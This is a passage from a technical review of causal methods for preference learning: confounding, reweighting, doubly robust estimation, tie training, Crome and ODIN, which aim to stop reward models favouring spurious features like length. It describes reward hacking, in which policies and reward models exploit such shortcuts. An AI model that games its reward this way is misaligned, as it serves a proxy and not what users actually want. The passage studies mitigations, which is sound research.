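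Latent overlap still held formally, since a correlation of 0.9 leaves some pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, but there are few of them. If each quality is equally likely to favour either response, the two qualities favour different responses in $(1-\rho)/2$ of pairs, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That is half of all pairs at a correlation of 0, but only one in 20 at 0.9. In a simple linear model, the variance of the estimated effects grows as $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so estimating the separate effects of two features with a correlation of 0.9 takes about five times as much data as with uncorrelated ones. For a dataset of fixed size, how often each combination occurs therefore matters as well as whether it occurs at all.

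### When a person's goal shapes both prompt and judgement

In chat data, the person who judges the responses has often written the prompt too, so the prompt's wording can be confounded with the judge's preferences. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who word their questions differently from lay people and also prefer different answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this misleads a reward model. Suppose half of an assistant's users are experts and half are lay users. Experts word 90 per cent of their prompts technically, and lay users 10 per cent. When choosing between a technical answer and a plain one, experts prefer the technical answer 80 per cent of the time and lay users 30 per cent, regardless of how they worded the prompt.

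| | Technical prompts | Plain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share written by experts | 90% | 10% |
| Experts who prefer the technical answer | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users who prefer the technical answer | 30% | 30% |
| All users who prefer the technical answer | 75% | 35% |

The wording of the prompt affects nobody's preference, yet the bottom row shows a gap of 40 percentage points. A reward model that receives only the text will learn to favour technical answers to technical prompts, with a reward difference of $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10. This prediction works while most technical prompts come from experts, but it fails for a patient who pastes in a sentence from a hospital letter, because the correct reward difference for lay users is −0.85.

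The standard remedy is backdoor adjustment, which estimates the preference within each group and then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of all users rather than its share of the people who wrote that kind of prompt. Here this gives 55 per cent for both wordings, which removes the false effect. But neither group's actual preference is 55 per cent, and a policy trained on that figure would still lean towards technical answers for lay users. If the assistant can find out which group a user belongs to, it should use that group's figure.

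Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build this adjustment into DPO in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They insert a description of the confounder, such as the user's group, into the prompt and average over its possible values. They assume that the data include every confounder, which is rarely plausible. Their published algorithm is also flawed because it pairs each label with every value of the confounder, or with randomly drawn ones, instead of only the value for the person who gave the label. With enough data from the medical example, it would learn 75 per cent for technical prompts under both "expert" and "lay user", so the average would still be 75 per cent. Their reported gains over ordinary DPO therefore probably have another cause.

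HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, contains the same kind of confounding, because people's goals affected both the prompts they wrote and how they judged the responses. According to Le, Nguyen and colleagues, people with the helpfulness goal wrote prompts such as a request for a poem about friendship, and preferred the more helpful response. People with the harmlessness goal tried to provoke unsafe output, for example by asking how to hack a phone, and preferred the safer response.

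For their second experiment, in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar varied how strongly the user's goal went with the type of prompt. They compared three reward models:

- The base model was a single network with no special structure.
- The multi-head model used one shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each goal.
- The adversarial model also had a training penalty on any representation from which a classifier could recover the user's goal. This was meant to stop it from using the type of prompt as a stand-in for the goal.

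The hardest test used inconsistent cases, which combine a prompt typical of one goal with a judge who has the other goal. When goal and prompt type matched perfectly in training, all three models did only slightly better than guessing on these cases. The base model, the simplest of the three, ranked 54.9 per cent correctly, the multi-head model 53.8 per cent and the adversarial model 53.5 per cent.

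When prompt type and goal match perfectly, the training data contain no safety judgements of poems and no helpfulness judgements of questions about hacking, so any rule for those cases fits the data equally well. Each output of the multi-head model learns from only one type of prompt and has to extrapolate to the other. The adversarial penalty can even make predictions worse, because the goal can be predicted exactly from the prompt type, and hiding the goal therefore means discarding the difference between poems and hacking. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar find that causally inspired designs can improve robustness, but these designs can only use overlap that is present in the data.

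The experiment was also easier than most real cases because the goals were observed, which Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar list as a limitation. A developer without a record of people's goals would first have to infer them, perhaps from the same prompts and labels that the goals confound. The paper recommends targeted interventions in data collection, which here would mean asking people with each goal to judge prompts typical of the other goal.

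### Feedback from ordinary use

Companies have far more logged feedback, such as votes, clicks and thumbs-up ratings, than purpose-made comparisons, but nobody assigned the responses to users at random. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows how this can affect a policy. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays receive higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions show a similar pattern, and their scores track the number of views, so the cause is probably traffic rather than better writing.

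Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, then trained models on the site's answers and scores. After supervised fine-tuning, 13.7 per cent of generated answers contained the word "Happy", close to the one in seven expected if every day had equally many answers. After DPO on pairs ranked by score, the share rose to 21.2 per cent. The weekday effect on scores was real, but the phrase was artificial, and DPO amplified it even though it had not influenced the votes.

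Loghmani estimates the effect of known confounders and removes it from the reward, for instance by measuring each answer against the average for its weekday. Removing the suspect feature's influence on the score altogether can instead discard real information. For example, a rental site may find that listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings, largely because those rooms are cheap. The word may still help to sell a cheap room, and removing only the effect of price keeps that benefit, whereas ignoring the word loses it. In the simulations in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, where a feature's real effect was mixed with a confounder's in this way, removing the confounder's effect scored over 16 per cent higher than ODIN and other baselines, including methods that remove a feature's influence altogether. Like backdoor adjustment, the method works only for confounders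 that the company has identified and recorded. It can also remove too much. If better writers really did post on Mondays, subtracting the Monday average would penalise them.

### Reweighting the log

Another approach gives more weight to feedback that was unlikely to be recorded, by dividing one by the propensity, the probability of observing that feedback. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied this to web search, where people mostly look at the top results. If users look at the fifth result only 20 per cent of the time, a click on it counts five times. The estimate is unbiased only if users have some chance of looking at every position, which is again the positivity condition.

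*CausalRM* applies the idea to reward models. Because users tend to rate responses they feel strongly about, it weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that a user would rate that response. It also corrects for mistaken ratings. The weighting may not be enough if people's decision to leave a rating depends on whether they liked the response. Suppose 1,000 people read a response, 700 like it and 300 dislike it, but only 5 per cent of those who like it leave a rating, compared with 20 per cent of those who dislike it. The log then contains 35 positive and 60 negative ratings, an approval rate of 37 per cent when the true rate is 70. A weight based only on the response multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the approval rate stays at 37 per cent. Weights of 20 for positive ratings and 5 for negative ones would recover the true rate, but the company can't calculate them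 from the log because it doesn't know what the users who left no rating thought.

Random assignment avoids this difficulty, provided that everyone assigned a text gives a rating. Lin and colleagues use crowdsourced data in which each reader rates a randomly assigned text, so the assignment probabilities are known. To predict the average rating of texts from a new policy, they weight each rating by the text's probability under the policy divided by its probability of assignment. This requires overlap, because weighting cannot correct for texts that nobody was assigned. It also produces extreme weights. If the policy is 5 per cent more likely than the original source to produce each token of a 100-token response, the weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, so a few ratings can dominate the estimate.

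### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust methods combine weighting with a model that predicts the outcome. For a policy $\pi$ and texts drawn from a distribution $P$, the estimate of the average rating is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{P(y)}\big(R - \hat g(y)\big)\right],$$

where $R$ is the rating that a text received and $\hat g$ is the model's prediction of it. The first term is the predicted rating of the policy's own texts. The second uses the real ratings to correct the model's errors. If the predictions are right, the errors average to zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the second term cancels whatever bias the predictions have. Only one of the two needs to be correct.

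Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) extend this to comparisons in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They estimate how often judges would prefer the policy's responses to the reference model's, using a preference model for the predictions and the reference model's probabilities for the weights. The bias is at most proportional to the product of the errors in the predictions and the weights, so halving both errors cuts the bound to a quarter.

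In a test on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the judge, the true win rate was 68.1 per cent. Xu and colleagues replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with one that hadn't been fine-tuned, or both. The estimated win rate became accurate with enough data if either model was correct. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly fell after 800 comparisons.

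The benefit for trained policies was less uniform. In summarising Reddit posts, a policy trained to maximise this estimate beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5 to 98.5 per cent as judged by GPT-4o. In dialogue, the version that used a Bradley–Terry preference model beat PPO 57 per cent of the time but only roughly matched DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a broad set of instructions from outside the training data, the method did about as well as DPO variants designed for noisy labels. That fits the theory, which guarantees an accurate win rate only on prompts like those in the data. The theory also assumes a limit on the size of the weights. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap them, which stabilises training but reintroduces some bias.

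### Hidden confounders

None of these corrections can deal with an unrecorded confounder, but an instrumental variable sometimes can. An instrumental variable changes the response, has no link to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the change in the response. Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a setting that makes answers 50 words longer on average, and approval rises by 2 percentage points. The estimated effect of length is then 2/50, or 0.04 percentage points per word. In general, with instrument $Z$, treatment $D$ and outcome $Y$, the estimate is $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)/\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D)$.

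*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes this formula as a remedy for reward models that exploit surface features. But good instruments are hard to find for text. A setting that lengthens answers will usually also change their tone or add examples, and the formula would attribute the effects of those changes to length. The outcome must also be what the company cares about. If approval comes from a judge with a bias towards long answers, the formula correctly estimates the effect of length on a biased score. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that extra judgements from a biased judge only make the biased estimate more precise.

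A company with no good instrumental variable can still use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change its conclusion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this kind of analysis gives a range instead of a single number. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far hidden factors can shift the odds of receiving a treatment.

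A simplified version works for the 35 positive and 60 negative ratings above. If the company assumes that neither satisfied nor dissatisfied users were more than twice as likely as the other group to leave a rating, true approval lies between 23 and 54 per cent. If it allows a factor of four, the range is 13 to 70 per cent. The true rate was 70 per cent, which is above the first range and at the very top of the second. The company can't tell from the data which factor to use. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* leaves the choice to the decision-maker's prior beliefs, with bounds from another method as a possible guide. For preference data, Frauen and colleagues still list sensitivity analysis as a direction for research.

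## Why does more data not remove spurious features, and can added pairs do so?

If the data contain every combination of correctness and length, more comparisons should eventually separate the two, however strongly they correlate. However, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that, in their setting, a policy that learns from unlimited comparisons almost always gives some weight to spurious features, even though changing those features alone would never change a judge's preference. Both claims can be true because they rest on different assumptions about how well the model can measure what judges care about. Where it measures this poorly, more of the same data won't help, and several methods add pairs of equally good responses instead.

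### How the spurious weight arises

Moya and colleagues analyse log-linear policies, which give each response a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y))$. The vector $\phi$ lists the response's features, such as correctness and length, and $\theta$ holds a weight for each. From here on, $\theta$ means the change in the weights from the reference policy, and $\Delta$ means the winner's features minus the loser's. DPO then reduces to logistic regression on these differences, with the loss

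$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta \cdot \Delta)\big].$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta)\,\Delta] = 0$. This equation has no general closed solution. But if the margin $z = \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta$ is small, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Substituting this approximation gives

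$$\tfrac12\,\mu - \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

Here $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta]$ is the average difference between winners and losers, and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$ holds the average products of the differences. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains mean squares rather than variances because the mean isn't subtracted. Both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are properties of the data source, so more comparisons from that source make our estimates of them more precise but don't change them. The weights therefore converge to fixed values.

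Take one core feature and one spurious feature. Suppose that winners exceed losers by 0.5 on the core feature and by 0.3 on the spurious one, that each difference has a mean square of 1, and that their average product is 0.4. Leaving out the common factor $2/\beta$, the weights are

$$\theta_{\text{core}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.4^2} = 0.45, \qquad \theta_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.4^2} = 0.12.$$

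The typical margin in this example is about 1, so the approximation is still reasonable.

The spurious weight has two sources, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias and correlation leakage. If the average product were 0, only mean bias would remain, and the weight would be 0.30 because winners have more of the spurious feature. If the average product stayed at 0.4 but winners and losers had equal amounts of the spurious feature, only correlation leakage would remain, and the weight would be −0.24. The policy would then penalise the feature, because subtracting it cancels variation in the core feature that is unrelated to winning. In the example, the two effects partly offset each other.

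A spurious weight is harmless until the correlation changes. If, after release, the worse response has more of the spurious feature by the same 0.3, the average margin in favour of the better response falls by 27 per cent. Moya and colleagues split the policy's shortfall on new data into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, and a shift error, which doesn't depend on that number.

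### When more data is enough

The spurious weight in the example would be zero if winners exceeded losers by 0.2 on the spurious feature instead of 0.3. We would expect an excess of 0.2 if judges chose by the core feature alone, because winners have 0.5 more of the core feature and the spurious feature rises by 0.4 on average for each unit of it (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). So if a Bradley–Terry judge responds only to core features that the model measures correctly, unlimited data give a spurious weight of zero. This holds without the small-margin approximation, because the judge's own weights then minimise the exact loss.

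Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects can cancel, but they set this case aside because it would almost never happen if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ could take any values. However, when judgements come from the measured core features, the way the labels arise guarantees the cancellation. The theorem therefore matters when this condition fails, and in the example something must account for the remaining 0.1.

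A model may put weight on the spurious feature because the core feature measures quality poorly. Judges could also reward the spurious feature directly, but that would violate the theorem's assumption about preferences. Suppose judges respond only to true quality, which is not an input to the model. The core feature equals quality plus noise with a mean square of 0.25, and the spurious feature equals quality plus noise with a mean square of 1. The same formula then gives a spurious weight a quarter as large as the core weight. In general, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is the mean-square noise in the core feature divided by that in the spurious feature, so the spurious weight is zero only if the core feature has no noise.

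Using length as a signal of quality makes the reward model more accurate on the training distribution, since two noisy measurements predict quality better than one. If the pharmacy company's reward model can verify some doses but not others, length will still help it judge answers about the rest, even after a million more comparisons.

The experiments fit this explanation. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on comparisons that followed a hidden quality score. Ten core features reflected the score with a noise scale of 1.0, while a shortcut feature reflected it with a noise scale of 0.15. When they reversed the spurious correlations at test time, accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Since the shortcut was a better measure of quality than the core features, any good predictor would have used it. The synthetic data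 in *Selective Tie Learning* also come from a hidden utility that the core features only partly reveal.

Stopping training early can also leave weight on spurious features. At the first training step, the weights move in the direction of $\mu$, so any spurious feature that winners have more of gains weight immediately. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the labels depended on core features alone. The spurious weights rose, then drifted down, apparently towards zero, but were still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Language models are often trained for only one pass through their preference data, so training may end before such a correction is complete.

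### Can scale alone solve the problem?

The case for using a larger model is better than the case for adding more data. If a model gives weight to spurious features because it measures core features poorly, a model that measures them well should rely less on the spurious ones. The RM-Bench scores given earlier partly support this. Accuracy rose far more on hard pairs than on easy ones from the smaller to the larger Skywork-V2 model, but the older and much larger Skywork model shows that size doesn't guarantee this result.

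Optimists about scale add that a language model learns a lot about causes from pre-training text, before it sees any comparisons. Most people likewise learned from reading, not from running a trial, that smoking causes cancer. The optimists also argue that shortcuts are shallow patterns that fail somewhere in a sufficiently varied dataset, so a model should replace them with the true explanation as it learns to predict the data more accurately.

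Hidden variables are the main difficulty for this argument. Suppose the pharmacy company pools equal numbers of pairs from its two starting models. The longer answer is more correct in 80 per cent of pairs from one model and 40 per cent of pairs from the other, or 60 per cent overall. If the reward model relies on length and cannot distinguish which model wrote a pair, it can at best learn the overall rate of 60 per cent. That rate is wrong for both starting models, and more pairs from the same mixture only make the estimate of it more precise.

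A larger reward model might recognise one model's answers by their padding. It could then use a rate of 80 per cent for one model and 40 per cent for the other. Scale can help in this way whenever the hidden variable leaves traces in the text. But the reward model would still rely on length, and neither rate might apply to a third starting model. Retraining after release may likewise teach the reward model the new correlation without reducing its reliance on correlations, so it would fail again at the next change.

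Counterexamples do not always eliminate a shortcut either. Image classifiers can keep relying on the background even when some training photographs have misleading ones. Retraining only the last layer can correct this, which suggests that such networks have already learned the core features but give them too little weight. If the same is true of language models, scale may teach them the core features without correcting how heavily they weight those features relative to the shortcuts. A modest number of well-chosen comparisons could then correct the weighting even if a much larger ordinary dataset would not.

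Nobody has settled the dispute for preference data. To do so, researchers could train reward models of many sizes on the same comparisons, with a spurious correlation of known strength, and measure how the spurious weight changes with model size. Moya and colleagues varied the amount of data for their small network, but all their language-model experiments used the same 1-billion-parameter model.

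### How ties reduce the weight

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds ties to the ordinary comparisons. A tie is a pair of responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features. The developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

Random labels on ties are useful because of the shape of the loss. Suppose the policy favours the longer response in a tie by a margin of 2. The loss is 0.13 if the random label matches this preference and 2.13 if it doesn't, averaging 1.13. With a margin of 0, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore pushes the margin towards zero, and because the two responses have equal core features, it can do this only by reducing the spurious weights.

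The formula for the weights shows how large the effect is. Since the labels are random, ties add nothing to $\mu$. Since the core features match, they add only to the spurious part of $\Sigma$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties, the solution becomes

$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\left(\Sigma + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\right)^{-1}\mu.$$

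In the worked example, adding one tie for each ordinary pair, with spurious differences whose mean square is 4, raises the spurious entry of $\Sigma$ from 1 to 5. The core weight becomes 0.49, closer to the 0.50 it would have if the spurious feature didn't exist, and the spurious weight becomes 0.02. Reversing the correlation then lowers the average margin by 5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent without the ties.

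When both kinds of pair have spurious differences of equal size in every direction, Moya and colleagues derive a simple bound on the spurious weight that remains, as a share of the original:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\,s^2},$$

where $\lambda$ and $s^2$ are the mean squares of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. The bound for the worked example is 20 per cent, and the actual share is 17 per cent. With a single spurious feature and exact ties, as in the example, adding ties always shrinks the weight. With several, the proof needs a further condition, because some sets of ties could strengthen one form of reliance while weakening another. Ties also act only on features in which their responses differ. A thousand pairs that vary in length will do little about flattery.

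In the neural-network test, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25 to about 70 per cent when ties made up a quarter of the pairs. The benefit appeared only with larger training sets. With few pairs, ordinary estimation error was the bigger problem.

Moya and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Quality depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. In training, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. Ties made up 30 per cent of the pairs in the second and third rows of the table.

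| Training pairs | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that follow the training correlation | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties that differ sharply in irrelevant details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In the last row, accuracy is higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed. This can happen because, if the irrelevant details follow quality exactly, reversing them subtracts the same multiple of quality from every hotel's score, and the ranking stays correct as long as the core weight is larger than the spurious weight. Random details add noise that can change the ranking at any spurious weight. The column with the correlation removed is therefore a better measure of the remaining reliance on irrelevant details. In that column, accuracy was only 1 point higher with the sharply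 contrasting ties than with the other ties, though both kinds improved on ordinary pairs by about 8 points.

In a separate series of runs, making 10 per cent of the pairs ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half the 22.3-point gain from making 50 per cent of them ties.

### Borrowing a question to create a tie

In the hotel experiment, quality is known exactly, which is not true of real preference data. One way to work around this is to show two answers with a question that neither addresses. For example, an explanation of ibuprofen doses and a longer, clearer one are equally useless to someone asking how to repair a bicycle.

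RRM, a method for training robust reward models, uses such mismatched comparisons and gives these neutral pairs a soft label, meaning a target probability of 0.5 for each response. Averaged over the coin flips, a random label gives the same loss as a soft label of 0.5, so RRM's neutral pairs and tie training move the model in the same direction. Random labels add some sampling noise, but they work with an unmodified DPO loss. Moya and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

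Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine neutral pairs with pairs that differ in quality for a known reason. Their method, Crome, works in four steps:

1. A strong language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. A language model rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. It might put a wrong dose into a good answer, which should then lose to the original, or correct a poor answer, which should then win.
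3. The developer shows both the original and the rewritten pairs with an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. The developer keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, and trains a new reward model on these together with the original data.

In the second step, a request to make an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the new pair could teach the reward model to favour length. The third step counteracts this without requiring a list of spurious features in advance. It shows the model the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, because they still differ in length but the clearer one is no longer more useful.

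Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 per cent, and by up to 13.2 per cent in the safety category and 7.2 per cent in reasoning. Crome also did better on reWordBench than the methods they compared it with. The results most relevant to optimisation come from best-of-n selection, where Crome gave consistent gains as n increased on RewardBench, the safety test WildGuardTest and the maths test GSM8K. But Crome adds pairs that differ in quality as well as tied pairs, so these gains don't measure what the ties contribute.

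Mismatched questions have two weaknesses. First, a neural network could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic and still reward it in ordinary use, whereas in a log-linear model a lower weight on length applies everywhere. Second, some qualities don't depend on the question. An answer that contains instructions for making a weapon is worse than a harmless one, whatever the user asked, so labelling the pair as a tie would be wrong. Crome's large gain on safety suggests that such labels did little damage overall, perhaps because the model learned the difference from Crome's other pairs.

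### Choosing which ties to add

RRM and Crome both train on many added pairs, which takes more computation. *Selective Tie Learning* looks for a small subset that provides most of the benefit. Training on a tie changes nothing if the policy already gives the two responses equal rewards, so some ties must matter more than others.

The developer first trains a policy on the ordinary comparisons alone, then scores each candidate tie by the absolute value of the policy's margin on it. Scoring requires only running the policy and the reference model on the two responses. The developer keeps the ties with the largest margins, labels them at random, and trains a new policy on the ordinary comparisons and these ties.

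For a log-linear policy, the pull of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, which is zero at a margin of zero and levels off for large margins. How much this reduces spurious reliance also depends on the direction of the pull. To compute the direction, a developer would need to know the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. But if the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed and vary in the same way as those in the ordinary data, the expected benefit is proportional to

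$$m \tanh(m/2).$$

By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. Ranking ties by margin is therefore the best rule for a developer who sees only the margins.

In a log-linear simulation with 1,000 comparisons and 500 candidate ties, the full calculation of each tie's influence correctly predicted whether adding the tie would raise or lower reliance on spurious features in 99.8 per cent of cases. Some ties raised it. Ranking ties by margin alone worked almost as well, and 100 ties chosen this way gave the same accuracy under reversed correlations as about 300 chosen at random.

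The tests on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct used a new version of the hotel task and a task based on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. For the second task, the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis, usually more in the safe response. To create ties, they gave a hotel's profile the irrelevant details of another hotel, or removed the emojis from a safe response. At test time they reversed the correlations. With 500 ties, selection by margin reached 92.1 per cent on hotels and 68.4 per cent on emojis, while random selection reached 74.6 and 59.3 per cent. Random selection did not catch up on either task, even with 750 ties.

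These comparisons show the value of choosing among ties, but not the value of adding ties at all. They also come from tests with reversed correlations, where gains can look large. In the log-linear simulation with the correlation removed, accuracy was 71.0 per cent without ties, 77.1 per cent with 100 random ties and 80.2 per cent with 100 selected ones, so more than half of the gain came from adding ties at all. Adding the full pool of ties slightly lowered accuracy on the original distribution, from 86.0 to 84.2 per cent, as expected when a spurious feature carries real information there.

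Selecting ties saves less computation than one would expect from the number of ties alone, because the scores come from an extra policy that must first train on all the ordinary comparisons. Selection makes most sense for a developer who already has such a policy, or for whom checking each tie takes a lot of work.

### Who decides that two responses are equally good?

In the language-model tests of tie training, the researchers either computed quality from a formula or changed something that plainly didn't matter. For most qualities that developers care about, a person or another model would have to judge whether two responses are equally good. A judge who is swayed by length when choosing a winner may have the same bias when declaring a tie.

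Small random mistakes in choosing tied pairs do little harm. Moya and colleagues tested near-ties in which the core features also differed slightly, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious features, and reliance on the spurious features still fell sharply. But they drew the core and spurious differences independently, and with a biased judge the two would be correlated. If a judge overvalues length, the pairs the judge rates as equal will be those in which the longer response is slightly worse.

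Suppose the judge treats one unit of the spurious feature as worth $b$ units of the core feature. The judge then declares a tie when the response with one more spurious unit has $b$ fewer core units. By the formula for tie training, training pushes the policy's margin on these pairs to zero, and so pushes the spurious weight towards $b$ times the core weight. The results below are for the worked example, with the same number of ties as before.

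| Judge's bias $b$ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| No ties added | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

If the judge who certifies ties has a bias of 0.5, adding ties makes the policy rely more on the spurious feature. The break-even bias is about 0.26, the ratio of the two weights before any ties are added. So ties help only if the judge is less biased than the policy that ordinary comparisons alone produce.

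This suggests using two levels of effort. A company could collect most of its comparisons from quick judgements and have experts check a smaller set of ties carefully, perhaps with references and unlimited time. The ties would reduce the policy's reliance on anything that fools the quick judges but not the experts. They can also correct a policy that has learned the wrong thing from good labels, but they can't correct mistakes that the experts share. For example, tie training would not discourage invented citations that even the experts accept.

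The two-level approach needs testing, because the errors of quick and careful judges are probably related. Experts may also be able to certify ties only on short factual questions, and it is unclear whether the benefit would extend to long reports or computer code, where the damaging shortcuts appear.

An alternative is to ask the experts which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better and train on their choice. This uses more of their knowledge, but a small bias has the most influence when the responses are nearly equal. If the experts lean even slightly towards longer responses, most of the winners may be longer, and training will increase the weight on length. Random labels prevent this, at least when the two responses are equally good.

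Another alternative is to collect pairs in which the better response is shorter. Each of these pairs reduces the weight on length more than a tie does, but the developer has to know that length is the problem. Too many of them would also teach the policy to prefer short answers for their own sake, whereas the effect of an exact tie fades as the spurious weight approaches zero. Ties can also reduce reliance on features that nobody has thought of, if the tied responses happen to differ in them. A developer might therefore ask a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and then ask people to confirm that the quality is the same. Annotators can supply ties too, if they are allowed to mark two responses as equal and the developer keeps those pairs.

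Selecting ties by margin is especially vulnerable to mistaken ties. Suppose a pool of 5,000 candidate ties includes 250 pairs in which one response is better. A good policy will give many of those pairs large margins, so most of them could be among the 500 selected. Nearly half of the selected pairs would then be false ties, compared with about 5 per cent under random selection, and training on them would weaken the core features. The experiments in *Selective Tie Learning* could not reveal this problem because their ties were constructed to be equal. Crome's filter carries a similar risk, since it keeps pairs whose labels differ from an ordinary reward model's predictions. A developer could have experts recheck the 500 selected pairs before training, which would take a tenth of the work of checking the whole pool.

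## Can a reward model be built to separate causes of preference from correlates?

Tie training and augmentation change the comparisons that a reward model learns from. A developer can also keep the comparisons and change the network or its loss so that spurious features don't affect the score. Early methods require the developer to name the spurious feature, while newer ones try to identify it automatically. Some of the newer methods have better reported results, but it is harder to explain why they should work.

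### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs that read the same internal representation: a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to their sum and adds the term

$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $L$ is the response's length in tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of examples. The term is lowest when $r^L$ tracks length perfectly and $r^Q$ has no correlation with it. A further term pushes the two outputs to read perpendicular directions of the representation. The developer then discards $r^L$ and trains the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

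The training data were about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. In the test set, judges preferred the longer response in 66 per cent of pairs. ODIN cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. The results are less favourable when the test pairs are split by length.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
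|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Preferred response is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN still does worse than guessing when the better response is the shorter one. These figures imply that it picks the longer response in about 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary model and 66 per cent for the judges.

A score that has no correlation with length can still favour long responses, probably because ODIN measures the correlation across prompts, whereas preferences compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 words that score 1 and 2, and another has answers of 200 and 250 words that score 0.67 and 1.67. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point more. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because lowering every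 score for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the predicted preferences.

Partial removal still helped the policy. At a given length, GPT-4 rated policies trained on ODIN's score higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary policies were trained with length penalties and more tuning. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

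### A penalty for any named feature

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that these methods are meant to achieve. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if the spurious feature had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A score $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the feature if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$. We can't check this directly on ordinary data, because nobody knows exactly what a given 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. But invariance implies conditions that we can test on ordinary data. Under some assumptions, one such condition is that the score is statistically independent of the feature. If the feature is length, this means that long and short responses have the same distribution of scores.

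Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turn this condition into a penalty. They sort responses into bins by the spurious feature, such as length, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

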